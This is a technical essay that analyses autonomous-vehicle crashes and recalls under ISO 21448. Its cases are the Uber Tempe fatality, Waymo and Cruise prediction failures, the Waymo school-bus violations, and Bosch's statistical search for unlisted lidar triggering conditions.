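A degradation detector detects when the camera image is bad, so the developers don't need a list of dangerous places and times. A good detector therefore makes many scenarios safe that they never thought of. It also enforces the operational design domain, since a rule against driving in dense fog works only if the car can detect the fog. When the detector misses a bad image, the scenario remains unsafe, and the developers may believe that they have dealt with it.

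The same limit applies to NHTSA's request for the conditions that the system cannot recognise, because Tesla can list only those it has identified, which are in area 2. The others tend to be discovered through crashes, and then somebody has to recognise the condition's role in the crash. The labelling problem that Tesla described would be a serious gap in the monitoring that ISO 21448 requires after release, although the standard is not the basis of NHTSA's investigation. If a car crashes in low sun and the company's data do not mark the crash as one in poor visibility with FSD engaged, the scenario can stay in area 3 even after someone has been hurt.

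## The Uber test car that struck a pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide avenue in Tempe, Arizona. In some of the Tesla crashes, the system never detected the vehicle ahead, but the Uber car's radar detected Herzberg in good time, 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

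The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and automated driving system. An Uber employee, the "vehicle operator", sat behind the wheel to supervise. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Investigators found no mechanical defect either. The crash therefore falls within the subject of ISO 21448, although ISO published the provisional edition in January 2019, ten months after the crash, and the standard is written for series-production vehicles.

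### The last six seconds

Uber's system classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles or "other", meaning unknown. The class determined an object's "goal", Uber's term for its expected behaviour. Many newer systems learn expected behaviour from recorded traffic. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane generally had the goal of travelling along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The system predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history, which listed the object's previously detected locations.

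Herzberg was walking from the central reservation on the car's left towards the kerb on its right. The car was in the right-hand lane at about 72 km/h.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all later classes) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car | None |
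| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
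| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The car hit her at about 63 km/h, having slowed a little, mainly because its route included a right turn at the next junction. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass her on the side she was walking towards. That would have been a sensible manoeuvre around a stationary object, but 0.3 seconds later she had closed the gap on that side.

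### Why the system did not predict the crossing

A system needs at least two of an object's positions, taken at different times, to work out that the object is moving sideways. Whenever Uber's software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It changed Herzberg's classification at least six times, and each change left it with a single position and no direction of travel.

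The discarded positions were enough to predict the collision. The pedestrian had just entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact and was partly in the car's lane at 1.5 seconds. The left lane is 4.1 metres wide, so she was crossing at roughly 1.7 metres per second, a brisk walk. At that speed she would cover 6.6 metres in 3.9 seconds, enough to cross the left lane and get well into the car's lane. Almost four seconds before impact, a straight line through her earlier positions would already have met the car's path.

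The lost history explains only part of the failure. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the system consistently classified her as a bicycle while she moved almost two metres sideways. It was using her tracking history again by then, but still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Earlier, it had classified her as "other" for a full second and treated her as stationary throughout that second. The NTSB cautions that path prediction drew on many more factors than its timeline records. Even so, the goals seem to have outweighed the evidence of her movement, so keeping the history might not have helped enough unless the system also used it differently.

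The second weakness was in Uber's specification, which made no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. According to the final report's analysis, the system could identify these pedestrians but did not assign them a goal of crossing. It could still use their observed speed to predict a crossing, provided that it kept classifying them as pedestrians. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. One sentence in the final report suggests this too, but the analysis contradicts it.

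The two weaknesses made each other worse. The system could have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, despite the gap in the specification. If the specification had included mid-block crossing, a single correct classification could have put a crossing among the predicted paths, even without any history. But the system never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB does not establish why, though the outline of a person beside a bicycle, which fits neither a typical pedestrian nor a typical cyclist, may have contributed.

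Under ISO 21448, the unstable classification is a performance insufficiency, while the missing goal and the rule that discarded the history are insufficiencies of specification. A better classifier would have made the specification insufficiencies harder to notice, because they do the most damage when classification goes wrong.

An analyst can find a gap like the missing goal by working through a rule on paper. *Risk Management Core* (2023), a study of how to represent risk explicitly in automated driving, examines a rule that makes a car stop when a pedestrian near a crosswalk intends to use it. The study then moves the pedestrian to a point between the car and the crosswalk. The condition "near crosswalk" is no longer true, so the rule does not require the car to stop, even though the pedestrian is now closer to the car.

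### Emergency braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk (the rate of change of deceleration) above 5 m/s³. When the system detected one, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had introduced this "action suppression" because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when suppression began. If the car could still avoid the collision within the limits after that second, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If it could not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

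When the emergency began, the car was travelling at 70 km/h and was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. Tests by the Tempe police showed that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if full braking had begun instantly. Brakes take a few tenths of a second to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

Removing only the one-second delay would have achieved far less. At a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, deceleration takes 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. Braking as hard as the limits allowed from the first moment would have reduced the impact speed only from 63 to about 56 km/h. The jerk limit, which smoothed the ride and guarded against false alarms, therefore made emergency braking nearly useless at such short notice.

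All of this falls under SOTIF because the braking logic worked as designed and the design was inadequate. The NTSB accepts that briefly suppressing braking may be reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are common. It objects that Uber combined the suppression with a design that would not brake solely to reduce the severity of an impact, and relied on other weak safeguards.

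Volvo had already equipped the car with one of those safeguards, a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber's design switched both functions off whenever its own system was driving. Both companies considered the Volvo and Uber systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for which system took priority if both commanded braking.

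Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Volvo's system would have warned a driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 16 km/h. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which favours Volvo. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a real XC90 towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

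The conflict between the two systems was a technical problem within the scope of ISO 21448, which covers hazards from interactions between a vehicle's functions. Testing on public roads without an equivalent replacement was an organisational decision. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and agreed priority rules with Volvo, so the conflict could evidently be resolved.

### The operator as the last safeguard

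Uber relied on the operator because its own system's braking was limited and Volvo's was switched off. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, most recently from 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact. The NTSB calculates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It names her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

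It also lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight as contributing causes. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and become worse at it as the machine improves. This operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. In autumn 2017, Uber had removed the second employee from each car, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. They still caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018.

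Those 18 cases made an inattentive operator foreseeable. ISO includes reasonably foreseeable misuse in the standard's scope, and the crash closely resembles the standard's example of a motorway assistant that fails to detect an inattentive driver. A design that depends on an alert human but doesn't check for one is therefore a SOTIF matter. Staffing, supervision and discipline are organisational matters, as is the lack of a dedicated safety manager in Uber's division. The division gave that job to its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management.

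Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the victim's family out of court (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*).

### Unforeseeable or merely unspecified

A pedestrian crossing mid-block does not fit area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, even though the design did not include that scenario. Becker, summarising the provisional edition of the standard, describes unknown unsafe scenarios as those that are not known when the system is designed.

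Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, partly with motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the system was driving, though the report's analysis says "occasionally". At the crash site, a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath, and the city had put up signs telling people not to cross there. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a separate statement, noting that over 70% of pedestrian deaths in the United States occur between intersections and nearly 75% in the dark.

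So Uber's trainers and operators knew about people crossing mid-block, and only the software's specification left them out. Under the standard, the general scenario therefore belongs in area 2 (known hazardous), at least if the developers include everyone whose job was to prepare the cars for the road. Uber also had a countermeasure, the operator, but it was a poor one.

Area 3 better describes a narrower scenario in which a person pushes a bicycle across the road at night and the system keeps reclassifying the person until it is too late to brake. The NTSB does not report whether any engineer had considered this scenario before the crash. But the system recorded the class of each object it tracked, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Engineers could have searched those records for objects that changed class and checked how each change affected the predicted path.

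Other cases are harder to foresee. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, cites the standard's example of an unknown hazardous scenario, in which detection software ignores a skateboarder who moves faster than the pedestrians in its training data. Skateboarders are a familiar sight, but the link between their speed and a missed detection was hidden in the trained software. In San Francisco in 2023, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and dragged her along the road. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". That sequence is rare, but a developer could have planned for the more general case of a person close to the car who disappears from its sensors' view.

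Unforeseeable scenarios and unspecified ones need different remedies. Developers have to search for unforeseeable scenarios, for example with long test drives or simulation. They can find unspecified ones by comparing the specification with accident statistics and their own test drivers' reports. Another 50,000 trips would have added little in Tempe, because the operators had already encountered jaywalkers and nobody had turned that experience into a requirement.

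### What the board recommended and what Uber changed

The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment report from every company testing automated cars on public roads, and to evaluate these reports. Submitting one was voluntary, and only 16 companies had done so, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. The NTSB asked Arizona to make developers apply before testing, with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and to have a group of experts review the applications. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same, and Uber to finish introducing a formal safety management system.

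None of the six recommendations specifies how a car should classify objects or predict their paths. The board acknowledged that a standard measure of perception would be difficult to develop, and instead recommended scrutinizing a developer's safety plans as a whole.

Uber stopped testing the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 40 km/h. By then, its software kept an object's earlier positions when the object's class changed, and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. Uber had also removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, at which deceleration reaches 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds. Braking at this limit would have cut the impact speed in Tempe to roughly 37 km/h, even with the same late recognition. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed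 on, each car carried two employees, and a chime sounded when a camera detected that the employee in the driver's seat had looked away for several seconds.

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a software version from September 2018. It reported that the new version classified Herzberg correctly as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. With this version, the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided her.

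This is good evidence that the revised software could handle this particular crash, but weaker evidence about what caused it. The new version included other changes, and correct classification at 88 metres would have removed much of the original problem before the new rules for history and goals had any effect. A harder test would have been to force the pedestrian's classification to keep changing, as it did in 2018, and see whether the prediction held. Uber also told investigators that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms, but its cars were then driving at little more than half the speed of the car in Tempe.

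## Robotaxis that misjudged a towed pickup, an articulated bus and stopped school buses

Uber's engineers wrote the goals of road users into their software by hand. Most newer driving systems instead use neural networks trained on recorded traffic to predict how vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will move. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi subsidiary, both used such networks for much of their prediction, although their recall filings do not describe the models. Both companies have recalled cars that detected another vehicle in time but misjudged what it would do.

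### How a network learns to predict motion

Recorded traffic provides the correct answers for training a prediction network, because a test car's recording of the objects around it also shows where each one went over the next few seconds. Developers give the network one moment of the recording and adjust its weights until its forecasts come close to what happened next. For each object, the network receives a track of the last second or so, with position, speed, size, class and heading (the direction the object points). It also receives a map of lanes, crossings and traffic lights, along with the tracks of neighbouring road users, which matter because a driver closing in on a slow truck will probably brake or change lanes.

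The output is usually a handful of possible paths, each with its own probability, for every object over perhaps the next eight seconds. A single path would be a poor substitute because, if half the cars at a fork go left and half go right, a network limited to one path gets the smallest squared error by predicting the middle, where nobody drives.

To score a network, developers compare its paths with what the objects really did. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and the actual position over T moments:

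ADE = (1/T) · Σₜ |p̂ₜ − pₜ|

Here p̂ₜ is the predicted position at moment t and pₜ is the actual one. If the network predicts several paths, developers usually score only the one that came closest. The miss rate is the share of objects for which no predicted path ended near the true position, where "near" often means within 2 metres.

A rare kind of object hardly affects either score. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 vehicles, ten of which are being towed at an angle, and the developers compare their current network with a newly trained one.

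| | ADE, 9,990 ordinary vehicles | ADE, 10 vehicles on tow | ADE, all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current network | 0.80 m | 12 m | 0.811 m |
| New network | 0.78 m | 20 m | 0.799 m |

The new network has the better overall score, although its error for the towed vehicles is 8 metres larger. The miss rate can also improve while the network still misses every towed vehicle. If the current network misses 500 ordinary vehicles and the new one misses 480, and both miss all ten towed vehicles, the rate falls from 5.1% to 4.9%. A separate score for towed vehicles would reveal the problem, but only developers who had already thought of towed vehicles would calculate one. Public benchmarks typically split their results by broad class, so a towed pickup is grouped with other vehicles.

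The scores also don't measure how an error affects the car's own plan. A 2-metre error along a distant lane is harmless, but the same error sideways can make an occupied lane look free. Scoring only the closest predicted path also hides overconfidence. Suppose a network gives a 95% probability to a car pulling out and 5% to it stopping. If the car stops, the score is excellent because the 5% path matches, but the planner has prepared for the car to pull out. Some scores therefore take the probabilities into account.

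Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 270 vehicles over an error of this kind. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a vehicle creeping out of a driveway will continue into the robotaxi's lane. On 8 April 2025, in Las Vegas, a robotaxi slowed and steered right because it expected a passenger car to keep going, but the other driver had stopped to let it pass, and the two vehicles collided (Carrier Management, 2025). Zoox found in simulation that the problem arose only above 40 mph (64 km/h), probably because at lower speeds the robotaxi has time to correct its plan. It first resumed driverless service only in areas with lower maximum speeds, then returned to faster roads after updating the software on 16 and 17 April. In ISO 21448 terms, Zoox narrowed the ODD until it had modified the function.

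### A pickup that did not go where it pointed

On 11 December 2023, in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight along a center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane on its right. A driverless Waymo car approaching from behind in that travel lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

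A pickup towed backwards can roll on its front wheels, which steer. In the configuration Waymo describes, the rearmost axle has a significant steering angle, which holds the pickup at a slant and keeps it from following directly behind the tow truck. Heading is one of the most useful inputs to a prediction network because vehicles nearly always travel roughly where they point, but here it was misleading. In a public statement, Waymo (2024) blamed the wrong prediction on a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles.

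Waymo has not published the path its cars predicted, but a simple example shows how large the error could be. Suppose the tow truck travels at 10 metres per second and the pickup's body points 15 degrees away from the direction of travel. A prediction that follows the direction the body points puts the pickup 7.8 metres to the side after three seconds, about two lanes away, so the lane ahead looks free. Most wrong predictions do little damage because the system makes new ones several times a second and soon corrects them using the object's real movement. This pickup stayed at an angle, so each new prediction could repeat the error.

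The triggering condition was therefore a vehicle towed at a persistent angle. The performance insufficiency was in prediction, which handled ordinary traffic but not this arrangement, and the collisions revealed it. Waymo called the configuration exceptionally rare, which is plausible, but rarity protects a fleet less than it seems to because all the cars run the same software. A scenario that causes one car to fail will probably cause the next to fail too, as happened in the second collision.

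A recall in the United States begins when the manufacturer files a report with NHTSA describing a safety defect and its remedy. Robotaxi companies own their cars and can update them remotely, so the remedy is often in place before the report is filed. Waymo installed new software in all 444 affected cars between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. It discussed the collisions with NHTSA five times and filed the recall report on 16 February. Waymo did not explain in the report what the new software does differently.

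### A bus whose front section disappeared from view

San Francisco's transit agency runs many articulated buses, which have two sections connected by a flexible joint. On 23 March 2023, one pulled out of a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car, which at first perceived both sections. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one, and the bus then slowed. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the system wrongly determined that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would move with it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 16 km/h, a speed The Robot Report attributes to Cruise.

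An automated vehicle normally needs to keep track of objects that go out of sight, such as a cyclist behind a parked van, because forgetting them is dangerous. Cruise's system failed because it gave more weight to an assumption about the bus's hidden front section than to the visible motion of the rear section directly ahead. If a bus travelling at 10 m/s brakes gently at 2 m/s², after three seconds it is 9 metres short of where a constant-speed prediction would put it, which can be the whole gap between vehicles in city traffic.

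Cruise said the crash required three conditions. The system had to perceive both sections of the bus first, the rear section then had to completely hide the front one, and the bus had to slow down close to the car within a few seconds. That sequence is the triggering condition, and the insufficiency was in predicting the motion of articulated vehicles. Each element is ordinary, so a list of test scenarios could easily include articulated buses, hidden objects and braking vehicles but not this combination. In Claims Journal's *GM Recalls 300 Self-Driving Vehicles to Update Software After Crash* (2023), Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the incident unique but said the company did not expect its cars to hit a city bus "under any conditions".

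Cruise had introduced the software component responsible in a release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. It updated all 300 vehicles two days after the crash and determined that the problem would not recur. The public had little time to check this, because Cruise took its driverless cars off the road that October after one of them dragged a pedestrian.

A Waymo recall in November 2026 also involved something hidden from the car's view, in this case a police officer. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports a collision in which a Waymo car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles and that Waymo completed an update on 6 November.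 Waymo's public description concerns the response to hand signals and does not mention prediction.

### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 8 km/h for such a bus, then drove on before the arm had folded back. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this was the first known event caused by a defect for which the company recalled 3,067 cars.

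Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up what it calls priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A car yielding to a school bus could determine that it might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. The feature already existed, but this behaviour appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

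Prediction was only part of the cause of the violation. A motorist who thinks a school bus driver wants to move off still has to wait for the stop arm to fold back. Waymo's software prioritized getting out of the way over staying put, and the new prediction method made the system apply that priority beside stopped school buses. The remedy supports this reading, since Waymo changed the software so that avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority over remaining stationary for an active school bus. The filing mentions no repair to the prediction method, and the form's field for the cause is blank.

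The defect thus combined two multiple-point weaknesses. One was an insufficiency of specification, the wrong order of priorities, and the other was a prediction method that too readily classified the car as being in the way. The triggering condition was a school bus stopped where the system classified the car as blocking someone. Before the August release, the wrong priorities were present but apparently harmless in this situation, so observing the car's behavior in tests of the older software could not have revealed them.

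Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded the violations, and the district's police issued tickets. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that a media report about one incident prompted the agency to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo says it discovered the problem in October, when its engineers were analysing a rise in the number of cars passing stopped buses. On 30 October it decided to release a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and it installed the correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It decided to issue a recall on 2 December. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the defect and no collisions.

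The incident that prompted the federal investigation may not have had the same cause. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street to the right of the bus, crossed in front of it near children who were getting off, and turned left around it past the stop arm. Neither that letter nor Waymo's filing establishes whether the rule about priority vehicles caused the incident.

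### Violations after the fix

On 20 November 2025, the Austin Independent School District wrote to Waymo that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) dates five of them after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The rollout lasted until 17 November, so some of the cars may not have received the fix yet, which weakens these cases as evidence against it.

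That objection does not apply to the violations in the new year. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that violations continued after the recall and that the Austin count had reached 23 by late January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the remedy works. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date.

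The best-documented violation after the fix, described in NTSB's preliminary account *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), had a different cause. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction on an undivided road in Austin. The car stopped before any other vehicle did and sent a question to a remote assistant, an employee who can advise a driverless car from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms.

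No ranking of priorities in the car could have prevented this, because the new rule requires the car to remain stationary for an active school bus and the assistant had just told it that there wasn't one. The weaknesses were the car's uncertainty about the lights and a procedure that let the car proceed after one wrong answer. NHTSA had asked about this possibility six weeks earlier, in an information request that required Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

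Other evidence suggests several causes. In December 2025, Waymo collected data on the district's buses, apparently to help its cars recognise them better, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). A Waymo spokesperson told The Independent that the work covered various light patterns and conditions. Waymo would have had little reason to do this if the order of priorities had been the whole problem. Blad also reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. If any of them date from that spring, they happened months before the release that Waymo blames for the defect.

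Waymo says that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging, since its cars pass thousands of school buses a week. But part of the period fell in the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer catches it. The claim would be much easier to judge with the number of times the cars encountered stopped buses in those months. In December 2025, NHTSA requested such figures for each car. Both federal investigations were still open when the agencies last reported on them, which for NHTSA was in November 2026.

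### When a known hazard counts as fixed

ISO 21448's diagram shows a fix moving a scenario from area 2 (known hazardous) to area 1 (known safe) in a single step. At Waymo, "stopped school bus" turned out to cover many scenarios, in which a car can fail by yielding incorrectly, misreading the bus's lights or accepting bad advice. The November update fixed one of these causes of the violation, perhaps completely. The filing's claim of successful validation may therefore be correct, even though the update made little difference to children in Austin.

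A developer therefore has to distinguish between fixing a particular defect and making the car behave safely in the scenario. Replaying the recorded failures with new software tests whether the defect is gone. Testing whether the car now behaves safely requires many new encounters, with different buses, lights, streets and approach angles. If the updated software still failed in one encounter out of a thousand, two hundred staged encounters would pass without a failure 82% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰), and the developers might reasonably think they had finished. But a fleet that meets several thousand school buses a week would still have several violations a week.

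A software release can also reverse the move. Waymo's August release and Cruise's January release each introduced a hazard that, as far as the filings show, earlier software did not have. Repeating the old tests after every release would catch some of these changes. But a test that only required the car to stop for a school bus would have missed Waymo's hazard, because the cars stopped or slowed and then set off too early.

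A company can keep its cars away from a scenario while it waits for evidence. Austin's school district demanded that Waymo suspend service on school days from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon. Waymo refused, which is defensible because people who can't get a robotaxi may travel in cars whose drivers also pass school buses. Five human-driven vehicles passed the bus on 12 January. The district answered in The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". Both arguments depend on rates that nobody has published. But Waymo could have suspended service near active bus stops for a few weeks, which would have been a small loss compared with a child's injury. Zoox had accepted a similar restriction after a crash that hurt no one.

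Waymo had similar trouble with motorway construction zones, and recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 after cars had driven into closed ramps and work zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the cars failed to recognise the zone, or they wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards. The second resembles the school bus defect because in both, a sensible rule overrode a more important one. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three Waymo cars entered the same active closure on a motorway near Burlingame in November. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles noted that this happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action.

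The department barred Waymo's driverless cars from all Californian motorways on 11 November, and the ban stays in force until Waymo shows the department that its corrections work. Waymo then halted its motorway service nationwide. In the school bus recall, by contrast, Waymo declared its own remedy complete, and NHTSA formally questioned it only a year later.

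## Bosch's search for unlisted triggering conditions in lidar recordings

Waymo and Cruise learned about the towed pickup and the articulated bus from collisions. Test cars also record a great deal of uneventful driving, during which a perception system may have failed many times without consequence. The instructive failures are hard to find among thousands of ordinary scenes. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) describes a search method that researchers at the car supplier Bosch and the University of Kaiserslautern first presented in 2021. Experts list the triggering conditions they already know. A statistical test then picks out the recorded scenes that those conditions explain poorly, and the experts search these scenes for conditions missing from the list.

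Bosch's test car had four lidars on the corners of its roof. Each echo of a lidar's laser pulses gives one point in space. If neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they are 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres, so the back of a car 1.8 metres wide returns about five points in each row. If another vehicle covers half of it, only two or three remain. A neural network detected cars from these points, and the researchers compared its detections with the labelled positions of the cars. They counted a labelled car with no matching detection as a false negative, or miss.

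### The experts' network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. An arrow from occlusion to false negatives means that the probability of missing a car depends on how much of it other objects hide. The variables with arrows leading into X are its "parents". Multiplying the right entries from the tables gives the probability of any combination of values:

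P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

*Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2023) explains how two lidar experts designed the first network using their own experience, the list of scenario factors in ISO 21448 and the labels available in the data. They chose three conditions that directly affect false negatives: occlusion, truncation (part of the car lies outside the sensor's field of view) and reflection from the road. Weather affects road condition and illumination, which in turn affect reflection. Occlusion has four possible values and the other two direct conditions have two each, so the table for false negatives needs 16 rows. A table that also included weather, road condition and illumination would need several hundred rows, many with hardly any data.

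Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. This network has no arrow from weather to false negatives, so weather can affect them only through the road surface and the light. In reality, raindrops also scatter laser pulses on their way to a car.

Software can learn the arrows from data, but the number of possible diagrams grows exponentially with the number of variables, and it can connect only labelled variables. Adee and colleagues preferred experts partly because a person looking at a scene can name something that has no label.

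### Finding the scenes that the network explains poorly

The researchers randomly assigned 80% of the data to training and 20% to testing, and repeated this several times. Each probability in the tables is a simple proportion of the training cases:

θ(x | u) = M(u, x) / M(u)

Here M(u) is the number of cases whose parents have the values u, and M(u, x) is the number of those in which the outcome was x. If 800 cars in the training data were fully visible and the system missed 16 of them, the probability of missing a fully visible car is 2%.

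Each car in the test data then gets the probability of what happened to it, which is 2% for a visible car that the system missed and 98% for one it detected. To judge how rare that is, the method counts the training cases with a lower probability (L) and those with the same probability (E), out of M in total. Because many cases are tied, the result is a range of p-values:

p_min = L / (M + 1)  and  p_max = (L + E + 1) / (M + 1)

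A case scores 1 if the whole range is below a significance level α, and 0 if the whole range is above it. If the range includes α, the score is (α − p_min) / (p_max − p_min). The method flags a scene with N cars when their scores add up to more than αN. With α set at 5%, a scene with 20 cars is flagged if the total is above 1. The researchers chose 5% only because earlier work on anomaly detection had used it.

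Suppose there are 1,000 training cases, and the first network has occlusion as its only condition, with the values "visible" and "hidden".

| Outcome | Training cases | Probability, first network | Score | Probability with traffic density added | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible car missed, light traffic | 2 | 2% | 1 | 0.3% | 1 |
| Visible car missed, dense traffic | 14 | 2% | 1 | 35% | 0 |
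| Hidden car missed | 60 | 30% | 0.56 | 30% | 0.79 |
| Hidden car detected | 140 | 70% | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| Visible car detected, dense traffic | 26 | 98% | 0 | 65% | 0 |
| Visible car detected, light traffic | 758 | 98% | 0 | 99.7% | 0 |

In a test scene with 20 cars in dense traffic, the system misses two visible cars and detects the rest. The scene scores 2, so the method flags it. An expert notices the heavy traffic and adds traffic density to the network. In the relearned table, the probability of missing a visible car in dense traffic is 35%, because the system missed 14 of 40 such cars. The two misses no longer count as rare, so the method stops flagging the scene.

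The method looks for improbable outcomes, which are not always failures. If the system nearly always misses cars under some combination of conditions, the improbable outcome is detecting one. The method may therefore never flag a scene for a well-known weakness that the network already describes accurately, however dangerous the weakness is.

### What the experts found

On average, the method flagged 3.68% of the test scenes, few enough for people to inspect one by one. The researchers ran it separately for false negatives, occlusion and reflection, and for each variable the experts inspected the random split with the most flagged scenes. In the false-negative test, they saw a possible new triggering condition in 33 scenes and nothing unusual in 29, which they classed as random occurrences.

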